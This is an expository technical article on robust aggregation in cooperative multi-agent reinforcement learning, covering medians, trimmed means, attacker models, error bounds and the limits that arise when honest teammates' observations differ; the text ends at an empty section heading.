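# Robust aggregation of teammate messages: medians, trimmed means, clipping and attention discounting

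## How agents combine teammates' messages, and what a lying teammate can do

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains a group of agents, such as simulated cars or game characters, by trial and error to earn a shared reward. In most such tasks each agent sees only a small part of the world, so designers often let the agents send one another vectors of numbers, whose meaning the agents learn during training. A receiver's neural network usually expects a single input of fixed size, so the receiver needs an aggregator, a rule that combines the incoming vectors into one. The common choices are an average and a weighted average, but a single sender can move either result any distance. Robust aggregation instead uses rules that limit the damage a few false messages can do. The best-known rules, the median and the trimmed mean, come from statistics. Most of the guarantees for them in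 machine learning concern federated learning, where many devices train one shared model.

### From observation to action

*Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual formal model, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. At each time step, every agent observes only part of the state and picks an action. The team then earns one reward r, and the agents together try to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

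Communication adds two steps between seeing and acting. An encoder, a trained network, turns the agent's observation into a message of d numbers. The aggregator merges the n messages that reach a receiver, and the receiver's policy picks an action from the merged vector and the receiver's own observation. Messages tend to be short. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021)

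, used vectors of 64 numbers in one architecture and of 48 in another.

In the best-known systems, all agents run copies of the same encoder, so the seventh number in one teammate's message means the same thing as the seventh number in another's. Without this shared meaning, a coordinate-by-coordinate median would make little sense. Training also passes error signals from the receiver back through the aggregator into the senders' encoder. The encoder therefore adapts to the aggregator used in training, and switching to a different one afterward will probably cause problems.

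Communication can greatly improve a team's performance. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, tested their model CommNet on a traffic junction where up to ten cars cross a 14 × 14 grid. Each car sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it and can only advance or brake, and a run fails if any cars collide. With the best of three network types, cars failed in 9.4% of runs without a communication channel and 1.6% with one. Even when the cars could see nothing, the communicating team succeeded in 90% of runs. A false message could do a lot of harm to agents that depend this heavily on their teammates.

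### The mean and softmax attention

CommNet merges by plain averaging. If the receiver gets messages m₁ to mₙ, the merged vector c is

c = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

The order of the senders makes no difference, and dividing by n keeps the result on the same scale as cars enter and leave.

Attention replaces the equal shares with learned ones. In Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, each message has two parts, a signature k of 16 numbers and a value v of 32. The receiver computes a query q, also 16 numbers, from its own internal state. It scores each sender by the dot product of q with that sender's signature, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that are positive and add up to 1:

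αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √s) / [exp(q·k₁ / √s) + … + exp(q·kₙ / √s)]

c = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Here s is the length of the signature. In one task, four agents search a picture for coloured shapes. When agent 2 passes over a blue patch, agent 4, whose target is blue, starts to give agent 2's messages a high weight and then walks to the patch. But each sender writes its own signature, so a malicious sender can influence how much weight its messages get.

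Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, sorted 32 systems by how they combine messages. Four weighted all senders equally, and twenty weighted them unequally, often using attention. The other eight concatenated the messages, which loses no information but makes the receiver's input grow with the team. Attention takes more computation than averaging and does not always perform better. In the StarCraft battles of *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026), attention beat the mean throughout the hardest scenario, but in two others the mean did about as well once messages could travel over enough hops.

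### One false message among five

Suppose that f of the n messages come from malicious senders. The receiver does not know which ones, and a malicious sender can send any d numbers and change them at each step. For example, if four honest senders put 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 in one coordinate, their average is 1.05. If a fifth, malicious sender puts 100 there, the mean becomes 104.2 / 5 = 20.84. The malicious sender can bring the mean to any target t by sending 5t − 4.2.

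The median is the middle of the five sorted values, 1.1. The trimmed mean with b = 1 drops the largest and smallest values, 100 and 0.9, and averages the other three, which also gives 1.1. Replacing the 100 with a million would change neither result.

| Fifth sender's value | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.84 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| −100 | −19.16 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

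Both robust rules stay between 1.0 and 1.1 whatever the fifth sender does, at most 0.05 from the honest average. In the last row, where the malicious sender copies the highest honest value, they do slightly worse than the mean they replace. The mean is off by 0.03 and the median by 0.05.

The breakdown point of an aggregator is the fraction of malicious messages above which the attacker can move the result arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean and for plain softmax attention, where every weight is above zero and the values have no limit. A sender with a weight of 1% that sends 10,000 still adds 100 to the result. With five messages, the median withstands two malicious senders and fails at three, while the trimmed mean withstands b. If the sender of 1.2 also switches to 100, the trimmed mean with b = 1 jumps to about 34, while the median stays at 1.1. Proofs for larger teams and longer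 vectors use the same counting argument.

Honest spread is how much the honest messages differ from one another at the same moment. The malicious sender in the example can barely move the median because the two middle honest values, 1.0 and 1.1, are close together. If they were 1 and 6, the sender could set the median anywhere from 1 to 6 without sending a suspicious number. A high breakdown point doesn't prevent this, since it only rules out unlimited damage.

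### What the attacker controls and knows

Researchers differ on how much power to give the attacker. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that honest agents do not know who is malicious, and that malicious agents stay covert by not coordinating. The second assumption weakens the attacker. A proof that allows f arbitrary vectors also covers senders who collude.

Other work assumes that the attacker alters messages in transit. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies an adversary that intercepts some of the messages bound for a single victim and changes each by no more than a set distance. For the aggregator, k altered messages are equivalent to k malicious senders, except that the size of each change is limited. Liu and colleagues describe a stronger attacker, which has probability p of replacing each message with arbitrary content, so f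 varies from step to step. With five messages and p = 0.3, and assuming independent replacements, three or more are false in about 16% of steps. In those steps the false messages are a majority and can control even a median.

For the attacker's knowledge, the most useful scale comes from Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, who distinguished four levels:

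- A faulty sender pursues no goal. It is broken, and its numbers may be noise.
- A naive sender knows the team's encoder and policy, and how the aggregator treats ordinary messages, but makes no attempt to evade a check. In the example it would work out 5t − 4.2 and send that.
- A cautious sender knows that some check may exist, though not which, and so keeps within the range of normal messages. It would send 1.2 at most.
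- An omniscient sender knows the exact aggregator and any detector, and computes the most harmful message that gets past them.

Their own filter, which discounts messages that fit badly with the others, withstood all but the best-informed senders. The omniscient level is close to a white-box attack in security research, which the attacker computes with full knowledge of the aggregator and the receiver's policy. Standen and colleagues assumed this much knowledge to measure the worst case, while Xue and colleagues rejected the assumption as too idealistic for many real situations. That rejection seems too optimistic for teams of identical agents. If every agent runs the same encoder, aggregator and policy, an attacker who captures one agent holds a copy of all three, though they may not be able to read it.

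### How much damage one agent has done

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a cooperative team on a grid, froze it, and replaced one member with an agent that learned to maximise only its own reward. In a path-planning task with 16 agents, the cooperative agents earned an average return of 28.0 when the new agent could not use the communication channel and 8.9 when it could. The new agent's own return rose from 17.8 to 37.7. A fully cooperative team with no channel earned 22.4, so the cooperative agents did worse with a compromised channel than that team did without one, although the two teams are not quite comparable. In the two tasks where agents had to cover ground, a decoder trained to translate messages back into observations showed that the new agent was sending false maps of where it had been, though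 it was never told to lie.

The lying depended on competition. When the agents did not compete for the same cells, access to the channel made no difference to the results. Freezing the team also made it easier to deceive. Once its members resumed training alongside the liar, their path-planning return recovered to 27.1, but a deployed team facing a new attacker would not have had that training.

Xue and colleagues trained an attacker network to choose the messages of one randomly selected agent so as to lower the team's shared reward, with a penalty for straying far from the honest message. Early in training, when the attacker's output was close to random noise, CommNet's performance barely changed. The trained attacker cut CommNet's return by 40% and 33% in two variants of a hunting game, so random faults are a poor substitute for a trained attack. TarMAC's success rate at the traffic junction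 fell from 99.9% to 87.2% on the easy map. On the hard map it fell from 94.9% to 88.75%, with an interval of ±7.29 points, which is wide enough to include no loss.

The hunting game is also a case where no aggregator can help. It has three hunters, so under CommNet's formula each honest hunter merges two messages, one of them false. Replacing the mean with the median changes nothing, because the median of two numbers is their mean.

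### Messages, gradients and parameters

The evidence on robust merging comes from three kinds of shared vector, which behave differently. One kind is the messages that agents send each other while they act. Agents send new messages at every step, each a few dozen numbers long, and a false one distorts the receiver's next action and perhaps its memory.

Agents send gradients during training. In federated learning, each device uses its own data to compute the direction in which the shared model's parameters should move, and a server averages these directions and updates the parameters accordingly. A gradient has one number for each parameter, often millions in total, and a false one damages the model itself.

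Parameters are the trained weights of a network. In some systems each agent trains its own network and occasionally averages its weights with those of its neighbours, so false weights from a neighbour overwrite part of what the receiver has learned. In what Zhu and colleagues call parameter sharing, all agents instead use a single set of weights from the start and do not send any.

A median is computed the same way for agents' messages as for gradients, and any bound on its distance from the honest average still applies if the bound's conditions hold. Those conditions are harder to meet for messages. Honest gradients from devices with similar data are noisy estimates of one quantity, and more data per device shrinks the noise. Honest messages are supposed to differ because agents observe different things. For example, the agent standing on a blue patch may be the only one that can report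 it. Errors in combining messages can also do more harm, because a car at a junction gets one chance to brake, whereas training takes thousands of steps over which small errors can partly cancel.

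## Proofs for the median and the trimmed mean

In the example with five senders, the median and the trimmed mean stayed between 1.0 and 1.1 whatever the malicious sender did. A counting argument explains why. It works for teams of any size in which most senders are honest, and it assumes nothing about how the honest messages are generated. The theorems that give error rates assume more, and one of their conditions nearly always fails when each sender contributes a single message.

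### Why the result stays within the honest range

In each coordinate, the receiver has n numbers, f of them from malicious senders, where f is below n/2. The median is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values when n is even. At least n/2 of the numbers are at or above each middle value, counting the value itself. If a middle value were larger than every honest value, all of those numbers would be malicious, so f would be at least n/2, which contradicts the assumption. By the same argument, no middle value is smaller than every honest value, so the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values.

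The trimmed mean drops b values at each end, where b must be at least f and n must exceed 2b so that some values remain to average. If a surviving value were larger than every honest value, the b values dropped from the top would be at least as large, so all b + 1 would be malicious, which is more than f. The same argument applies at the low end, so the surviving values and their average lie in the honest range. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2020) contains a proof of this kind for machines that train models without a central server.

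*Simple Gradecast Based Algorithms* (2010) describes a problem in distributed computing called approximate agreement, where each node starts with a number and some nodes are faulty. A solution must satisfy validity, meaning that every honest node's output lies in the range of the honest inputs, and agreement, meaning that any two honest outputs are nearly equal. A single round of medians gives only validity. For example, a malicious teammate could send 100 to one receiver and −100 to another, and their medians would be 1.1 and 1.0. Protocols that also achieve agreement take several rounds of messages, and a team that must act at every step may not have time for them.

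### How far a malicious sender can move the result

The honest range can be wide, but the attacker usually can't reach all of it. Write h(1) for the smallest honest value, h(2) for the next, and so on up to h(n − f). Now sort all n received values and look at the one in place j. At least j − f of the j smallest values are honest, so this value is at least h(j − f). It is at most h(j), because the j smallest honest values are all in the list. When n is odd, the median is the value in place (n + 1)/2, which gives

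h((n + 1)/2 − f) ≤ median ≤ h((n + 1)/2)

The trimmed mean averages the values in places b + 1 through n − b, so it lies between the average of h(b + 1 − f) through h(n − b − f) and the average of h(b + 1) through h(n − b). No tighter limits are possible, because the attacker can reach the upper limits by sending f very large values and the lower limits by sending f very negative ones.

With honest values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the median and the trimmed mean have the same limits only by coincidence, because they depend on different parts of the honest list. One malicious sender in five can move the median by up to h(3) − h(2) and the trimmed mean by up to (h(4) − h(1))/3. With honest values of 0, 1.0, 1.1 and 5, these ranges are 0.1 for the median and 1.67 for the trimmed mean. With 1, 1, 6 and 6, they are 5 for the median and still 1.67 for the trimmed mean.

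### Distance from the honest average

A policy trained with averaging expects the average of the honest messages, so what matters is how far the merged vector is from that. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, defined a robustness coefficient κ, the smallest number for which

(distance from the honest average)² ≤ κ × (honest variance)

holds for every possible set of n vectors and every choice of f malicious senders. The honest variance is the average squared distance of the honest messages from their own average. They proved these limits:

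- for the trimmed mean with b = f, κ is at most 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)²
- for the median, κ is at most 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)²
- for any aggregator at all, κ is at least f/(n − 2f)

The proof for the median uses the fact that the median has the smallest total distance to the n values. Let δ be the distance between the median and the honest average. An honest value at distance r from the honest average is at least δ − r from the median, so moving from the average to the median adds at least δ − 2r to its distance. The same move reduces the distance to each of the f malicious values by at most δ. Since the median minimizes the total distance, the total cannot grow, so (n − f)δ − 2R − fδ ≤ 0, where R is the sum of the honest distances r. Rearranging gives δ ≤ 2R/(n − 2f), and squaring this leads to the coefficient above. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) proves a version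 of these results without the squares, and *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) still uses the 2023 coefficients as its reference.

The key step for the trimmed mean is to pair each malicious value that survives trimming with two dropped honest values, one from the top and one from the bottom. If q malicious values survive, at most f − q of the f values dropped at the top are malicious, so at least q are honest, and the same is true at the bottom. Each survivor lies between its two honest values, so at least one of them is at least as far from the honest average as the survivor is. The spread of the honest values therefore bounds the error the survivors can cause.

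The lower limit comes from a case where the receiver cannot tell which message is false. Suppose it gets four 0s and a 1. If the 1 is false, the honest messages have zero variance, so the definition requires the aggregator to output 0. If one of the 0s is false, the honest average is 0.25, so the same output is wrong by 0.25.

The table gives the square roots of these limits, which are distances measured in honest standard deviations.

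| Team | Trimmed mean, at most | Median, at most | Any aggregator, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 malicious in 5 | 1.63 | 2.67 | 0.58 |
| 1 malicious in 10 | 0.92 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 malicious in 100 | 0.25 | 2.02 | 0.10 |

For small teams these limits are loose. The honest standard deviation in the running example is 0.11, so the limits allow errors of up to 0.18 for the trimmed mean and 0.30 for the median. The range proof already rules out errors above 0.15, and the true worst case is 0.05. Variance-based limits are more useful for large teams, where one unusual honest message widens the range a lot but hardly changes the variance. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) gives a similar limit for the trimmed mean that also assumes nothing about how the messages arise. This limit is based on a cap on how far any honest message lies from the honest average, and it is 0.14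 in the example.

The median's limit stays near 2 no matter how large the team is. Allouah and colleagues showed that better analysis could not bring it down to zero. If half the honest senders send −1 and half send +1, one malicious +1 moves the median to 1, one standard deviation from the honest average. Even without an attacker, the median only approximates the average. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) includes the classical result that the two differ by at most one standard deviation in each coordinate.

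### The theorems of Yin and colleagues

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied how much accuracy a learning system must give up to be robust. Each of n machines holds K data points, all drawn independently from one distribution. (The paper uses m for the number of machines and n for the number of data points on each.) The machines train a shared model as in federated learning, except that the server merges their gradients with the median or the trimmed mean. Of the n machines, f are malicious, and these may collude and may know all the data and the algorithm.

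Both results need the loss, which measures the model's error on the data, to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate. The other assumptions differ:

- The median needs the gradient of a single data point to have bounded variance and bounded skewness. Skewness here means the average cubed size of a deviation, divided by the cube of the standard deviation.
- The trimmed mean needs every coordinate of the gradient to be sub-exponential, so that large deviations become exponentially rare. This is a stronger requirement. The designer must also choose b to be at least f, which requires an upper estimate of f. The median needs no such estimate.

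For a strongly convex loss, one that curves upward at least as steeply as some fixed parabola, they proved that with high probability the model's error after T steps is at most

(1 − λ/(Λ + λ))ᵀ × (starting error) + 2Δ/λ

where λ is the loss's smallest curvature, Λ is its largest, and Δ limits the error in the merged gradient. The first part vanishes with more training, so Δ decides the final accuracy. Without constants, logarithms and the dependence on d, its size is

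trimmed mean: (f/n)/√K + 1/√(nK)

median: (f/n)/√K + 1/√(nK) + 1/K

assuming that b is a fixed multiple of f. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee*, explain the terms one by one. A gradient averaged over K data points has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√K. Multiplying this by f/n gives the bias that malicious machines introduce, and multiplying it by 1/√n gives the noise that remains after averaging over n machines. The 1/K term comes from skewness, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. Averages of many data points are nearly symmetric, which is why this term shrinks quickly.

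Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can beat the first two terms by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The trimmed mean is therefore near-optimal, as is the median if K is at least about as large as n. The same rates hold for losses that aren't strongly convex, but the theorems then bound the excess loss or the size of the gradient.

The first part of the proof shows that the merged gradient is close to the true one, and it carries over to messages. The second part does not. It shows that gradient descent tolerates the remaining error, because each step shrinks the model's distance from the best model by a fixed factor before adding a new error. A team of agents, like the car with one chance to brake, has no similar process that moves it back toward the right answer.

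In their experiments, the malicious machines trained on handwritten digits with flipped labels, so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8. With one malicious machine in ten, a convolutional network reached 77.3% accuracy with the mean, 87.4% with the median and 90.7% with the trimmed mean. Without an attack, it reached 94.3% with the mean. Flipped labels are a mild attack, and each honest gradient averaged about 600 images.

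### One data point per sender

A teammate's message describes what one agent sees at one moment, so the theorem's closest case is K = 1. The table shows how the terms change for ten senders, one of them malicious. Values are in units of the standard deviation of a single data point and omit constants and logarithms.

| Data points per sender | Malicious senders | Averaging noise | Skewness (median only) |
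|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 |

In federated learning, a designer can make the malicious senders' effect as small as desired by giving every machine more data. With only one observation per message, the term for their effect becomes f/n times the honest spread, which falls only if fewer senders are malicious or the honest messages become more alike. Training the encoder longer helps only if it leads to one of those changes. The averaging noise matters less here because it measures the distance to the mean of the whole distribution, and the receiver only needs the average of the honest messages actually sent.

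The trimmed mean's guarantee survives this change. Yin and colleagues note that its rate remains meaningful when each machine has only a few data points. One of their lemmas doesn't depend on K at all. If every honest value is within s of the honest average and b is at least f, the trimmed mean is off by at most

3(b/n)s / (1 − 2b/n)

In the example, b/n is 0.2, so the limit is s = 0.15, the same as in the range proof. With b/n = 0.1 the limit is 0.375s, and with b/n = 0.01 it is about 0.03s.

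The median does worse. Its theorem requires the sum of f/n, a sampling term and 0.4748 × skewness/√K to be below 1/2. Skewness in this sense is at least 1, so at K = 1 the last term is at least 0.4748, and the theorem covers fewer than one malicious sender in 40 at best. For normally distributed messages, the skewness is about 1.6 and the last term at K = 1 is 0.76, so the condition fails for a team of any size.

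That failure is little evidence against the median itself, because a normal distribution is symmetric and its median equals its mean. The proof relies on a general estimate of how quickly averages become normal, which is loose for data that are already normal. But the median can differ from the mean when messages are lopsided. If a coordinate is 1 for the tenth of agents that see an obstacle and 0 for the rest, its mean is 0.1 and its median is 0, with or without an attacker.

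All of these rates also assume that honest senders draw their messages independently from one distribution, but teammates who see different things don't. The range proof and the limits of Allouah and colleagues don't need this assumption, so they are safer to apply to messages.

### From a bounded error to a good action

Every result so far bounds the distance between the merged vector and the honest average. These bounds don't guarantee good actions or a high return for the team, because a small error in the merged vector can still produce a bad action.

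*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani et al., 2025) identifies this problem in a setting close to message passing. Several models each send a vector of class probabilities to a server, which averages them and picks the most probable class. In the paper's counterexample, the honest average is (1/2, 1/2 − ε, ε) for some small ε, so the server should pick class 1. If the aggregator instead outputs (1/2 − ε, 1/2, ε), which is about 1.4ε away, the server picks class 2. However small an aggregator's error, some honest average is close enough to a tie for that error to change the decision.

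They solve this by assuming a margin, a gap between the top two classes in the honest average. With a trimmed mean, the attacker can change the choice only when the margin is smaller than a multiple of the honest spread, measured as the largest standard deviation in any coordinate. Their formula gives a multiple of about 4.7 for one malicious sender in five and 0.7 for one in a hundred. Since the margin can't exceed 1, a team of five with one malicious sender gets no guarantee once the spread is above about 0.21, which is only a small disagreement among the honest models.

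For agents, the missing assumption concerns how sharply the receiver's policy reacts to the merged vector. Suppose the receiver gives each action a the score Q(c, a), an estimate of the return that would follow, and takes the action with the highest score. Suppose also that changing the merged vector by a distance δ changes no score by more than Lδ, where L is a constant. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz. If the honest average c leads to action a, and the merged vector c′ under attack leads to action a′, then

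Q(c, a′) ≥ Q(c′, a′) − Lδ ≥ Q(c′, a) − Lδ ≥ Q(c, a) − 2Lδ

The middle step holds because a′ has the highest score under c′. So the attack lowers the value of each decision by at most 2Lδ, by the receiver's own estimate, and if the best action leads the others by more than 2Lδ, the attack doesn't change the decision.

This also limits the loss in return, provided that the scores are accurate in every situation the attack leads to and the receiver keeps no memory that false messages could corrupt. If only one receiver is under attack, the loss is at most 2Lδ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, that is 10 out of a possible 100 when rewards range from 0 to 1 per step. With the trimmed mean's general limit of 0.18 in place of 0.05, the limit on the loss is 37.

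Ordinary training does not limit L. A policy with a very low L is easy to protect, but it barely reacts to messages and so gains little from communication. For example, a car that should brake when a teammate reports a hidden vehicle needs its scores to change a lot when the message changes.

Dhasade and colleagues tested 17 models, 4 of them malicious, with a trained network as the aggregator, and reported the worst accuracy across five attacks. Adding a trimmed mean to the network raised accuracy from 47.4% to 67.0% on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, but only from 46.0% to 47.0% on CIFAR-10, a gain well within the run-to-run variation.

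A proof can also limit the loss of return without relying on the merged vector. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) trains a policy that acts on small random samples of the messages, then combines its decisions over many samples. Under conditions that must hold at every step, each combined action is one that the policy would also have chosen from some sample of purely honest messages. The whole episode could therefore have happened without an attacker, so its return is no lower than the sampling policy's worst return on honest messages, which designers can estimate during training. The guarantee needs no limit on L, but the policy decides from only a few messages at a time, and its worst return may be low.

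## Why the proofs need honest teammates to send similar messages

Every limit in the previous section grows with the differences among honest teammates' messages. Much of the theory of federated learning treats those differences as noise. For example, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that every device draws its data from the same distribution. Under that assumption, dropping an unusual gradient loses little information, but an unusual message from a teammate may be the one the receiver most needs.

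### One scout, four teammates who saw nothing

Suppose five honest teammates search for a target, and each sends 1 if it has seen the target and 0 if it hasn't. Only one has seen it, so four send 0 and one sends 1. The median is 0. The trimmed mean with b = 1 drops the 1 and one of the 0s, so it is also 0.

The proofs still hold here. The result lies within the honest range and is 0.2, or half an honest standard deviation, from the honest average. But the receiver gets exactly the value it would have got if nobody had seen the target, so no policy network behind the aggregator can recover the report. The mean gives 0.2, which a network can learn to distinguish from 0.

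The same loss occurs in federated learning when some data are rare. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, trained on handwritten digits where half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed a second, and so on. There was no attack, but the model trained with the median learned only the two most common digits. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the loss by giving each worker different digits, some of them rare. With no malicious workers, the model reached 98.8% accuracy using the mean and 80.4% using the median. The test images had the same imbalance, so a model that knows only the two or three most common digits would score about 80.4%.

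### The same messages in two different situations

A cleverer aggregator can't solve this problem. Compare two situations:

- The scout is honest and the target is there. The receiver gets 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.
- The scout is malicious and there is no target. The receiver gets 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.

An aggregator that looks only at the messages must produce the same output in both situations, so it is wrong in at least one. A randomized rule that announces a target with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p in the first situation and p in the second, so its error probability is at least 1/2 in one of them. A trained network used in place of the median has the same limit. It can learn how often scouts lie during training, but the attacker decides how often they lie after deployment.

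In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues describe a server in the same position. A strange update may be an attack, which the server should ignore, or an especially valuable one from an honest worker with rare data.

The receiver can still choose which mistake to risk. If missing a target is much worse than walking to an empty cell, it should act on the scout's message, though a malicious teammate could then repeatedly send it to empty cells.

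### How many witnesses a fact needs

Call a teammate a witness if its observation covers the fact in question. Suppose that witnesses report the target and everyone else sends 0, which the receiver treats as no information. The receiver believes in the target once t teammates report it. Two conditions fix t and the number of witnesses, r:

- The malicious senders must not be able to invent a target. They can produce f matching reports, so t must be at least f + 1.
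- They must not be able to hide one. If f of the witnesses are malicious and stay silent, r − f reports remain, so r − f must be at least t.

Together these give r ≥ 2f + 1, and no other rule can work with fewer witnesses. If r is 2f or less and f of the witnesses stay silent, at most f reports remain. If the teammates who sent them were the faulty ones, they could have made the same reports about a target that doesn't exist.

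So a fact needs three witnesses if one sender is malicious, and five if two are. A fact that only one teammate can see is safe only when f is 0. Agents that watch the same place also explore less. In the traffic junction where CommNet was tested, ten cars saw nine cells each, so at most 30 of the 196 cells could have had three witnesses at once.

The median needs more witnesses than this, because teammates who saw nothing count as votes against the target. It outputs 1 only if more than half of all n messages are still 1 after f witnesses lie.

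| Team size | Malicious senders | Witnesses needed, any rule | Witnesses needed, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 11 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 21 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

A receiver needs only the smaller count if it takes the (f + 1)-th largest value, which is the second largest when f = 1. This works only if 0 means "nothing to report" and larger numbers mean "seen", and ordinary training does not push an encoder to follow that convention.

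### The error floor in federated learning

When honest workers hold different data, the same argument limits how good a trained model can be. Take a model with a single parameter x, and let worker i have the loss (x − aᵢ)²/2, so that its gradient is x − aᵢ. For n − f workers a is 0, and for the other f it is z. If those f workers are malicious, the best model is x = 0. If they are honest and f of the others are malicious, the best model is x = fz/(n − f). The server receives identical gradients in both cases, at every step. Whatever model it ends up with is therefore at least half that distance from the best one in one of the two cases. Writing V for the honest variance in the second case, this gives

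(error)² ≥ ¼ × f/(n − 2f) × V

With z = 1 and one malicious worker in five, the two best models are 0 and 0.25, so the server can't guarantee an error below 0.125. More data or training steps don't change this. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues proved a similar lower bound on the error of every algorithm, proportional to the malicious fraction times an upper bound on the honest variance.

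A fixed limit on the variance is often unrealistic, as Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed with ordinary least-squares regression. They allowed the variance to grow with the gradient instead:

honest variance ≤ G² + B² × (length of the average honest gradient)²

Under this condition, no algorithm can guarantee anything once the malicious fraction reaches 1/(2 + B²), which is below the usual 1/2 whenever B is above zero. In the proof, f workers have a strong pull toward one model, another f have an equally strong pull toward a different model, and the remaining n − 2f have almost no pull toward either. Either group of f could be the malicious one. Honest workers are the majority, but only f of them have a strong pull, and the f malicious workers cancel it.

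This is the witness count again, and the scout example falls exactly on the boundary. The honest messages 0, 0, 0 and 1 have an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875, which is three times the square of the average. Setting B² = 3 gives a threshold of 1/5, so one malicious sender in five is too many. The theorem is about training, but the same reasoning also applies to messages. If the scout could send any value z, a rule forced to output 0 would be wrong by z/4, which can be arbitrarily large.

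*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) splits the final error into a part that shrinks with more gradient computations and a part that doesn't. The second part is proportional to the standard deviation of the honest messages. For non-convex losses, the paper gives methods that bring this part within a constant factor of its lower limit, so better optimization could reduce it only a little further.

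Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, found the exact form of the floor, up to constants, for the usual method of gradient descent with a robust aggregator:

κG² / (1 − κB²)

The guarantee requires κB² to be below 1, where κ is the robustness coefficient from the previous section. With one malicious sender in five, the proven upper bound on κ is 7.1 for the median and 2.7 for the trimmed mean, so the guarantee covers B² only up to about 0.14 and 0.38, respectively. The scout's team has a B² of 3, which is above both limits.

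They also separated the effect of noise from that of real differences between the workers' data. If each worker sends a running average of its gradients, known as momentum, the part of the floor due to noise disappears. In a test with 17 honest workers, momentum brought robust training close to plain averaging when the data were similar and each gradient used a single image. When the workers' data differed sharply and each gradient used 64 images, a gap remained with or without momentum. Similarly, a team could smooth its messages over several time steps to remove sensor noise, but the scout's message would still differ from the others because only the scout had seen the target.

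Robust aggregation introduces some error even when every sender is honest. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Yang and colleagues that any aggregator able to withstand f malicious senders must, for some honest messages, differ from the mean by a squared error of at least f/(n − f) times the variance. In the scout example, the error equals this bound. A rule that withstands one malicious sender must output 0, but the true average is 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04, a quarter of the variance of 0.16.

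In federated learning, a model large enough to fit every honest worker's data at once removes the error floor, because all honest gradients vanish at the same solution and G is 0. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in the bucketing paper that training then converges to the right answer, provided B isn't too large. Agents have no equivalent at the moment they act, because nothing makes their observations agree.

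### Averaging messages before merging them

Bucketing, a remedy from federated learning, makes the inputs more alike before aggregation. It shuffles the vectors, averages them in groups of s, and applies the median or another robust rule to the group averages. This reduces the variance among honest groups by a factor of s. But one malicious vector corrupts its whole group's average, so the malicious fraction can rise by the same factor. With five messages in groups of at most two, two malicious senders can corrupt two of the three averages, enough to defeat the median, which would tolerate both senders without bucketing. In the rare-digits experiment, groups of two raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6%.

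Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in the paper that defined κ, replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, itself included. An aggregator with coefficient κ then has a coefficient of at most

8f(κ + 1)/(n − f)

With one malicious sender in 100, the mixing lowers the median's limit from 2.02 honest standard deviations to 0.64. With one in five, it raises the limit from 2.67 to 4.03, so the formula gives no improvement for a small team, though the mixing may still help in practice.

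Neither method recovers the scout's report. Bucketing leaves at most one of three groups above 0, so the median of the three is still 0. Nearest-neighbour mixing turns the scout's 1 into 0.25 and leaves the four 0s unchanged, so the median is again 0.

### Making messages comparable

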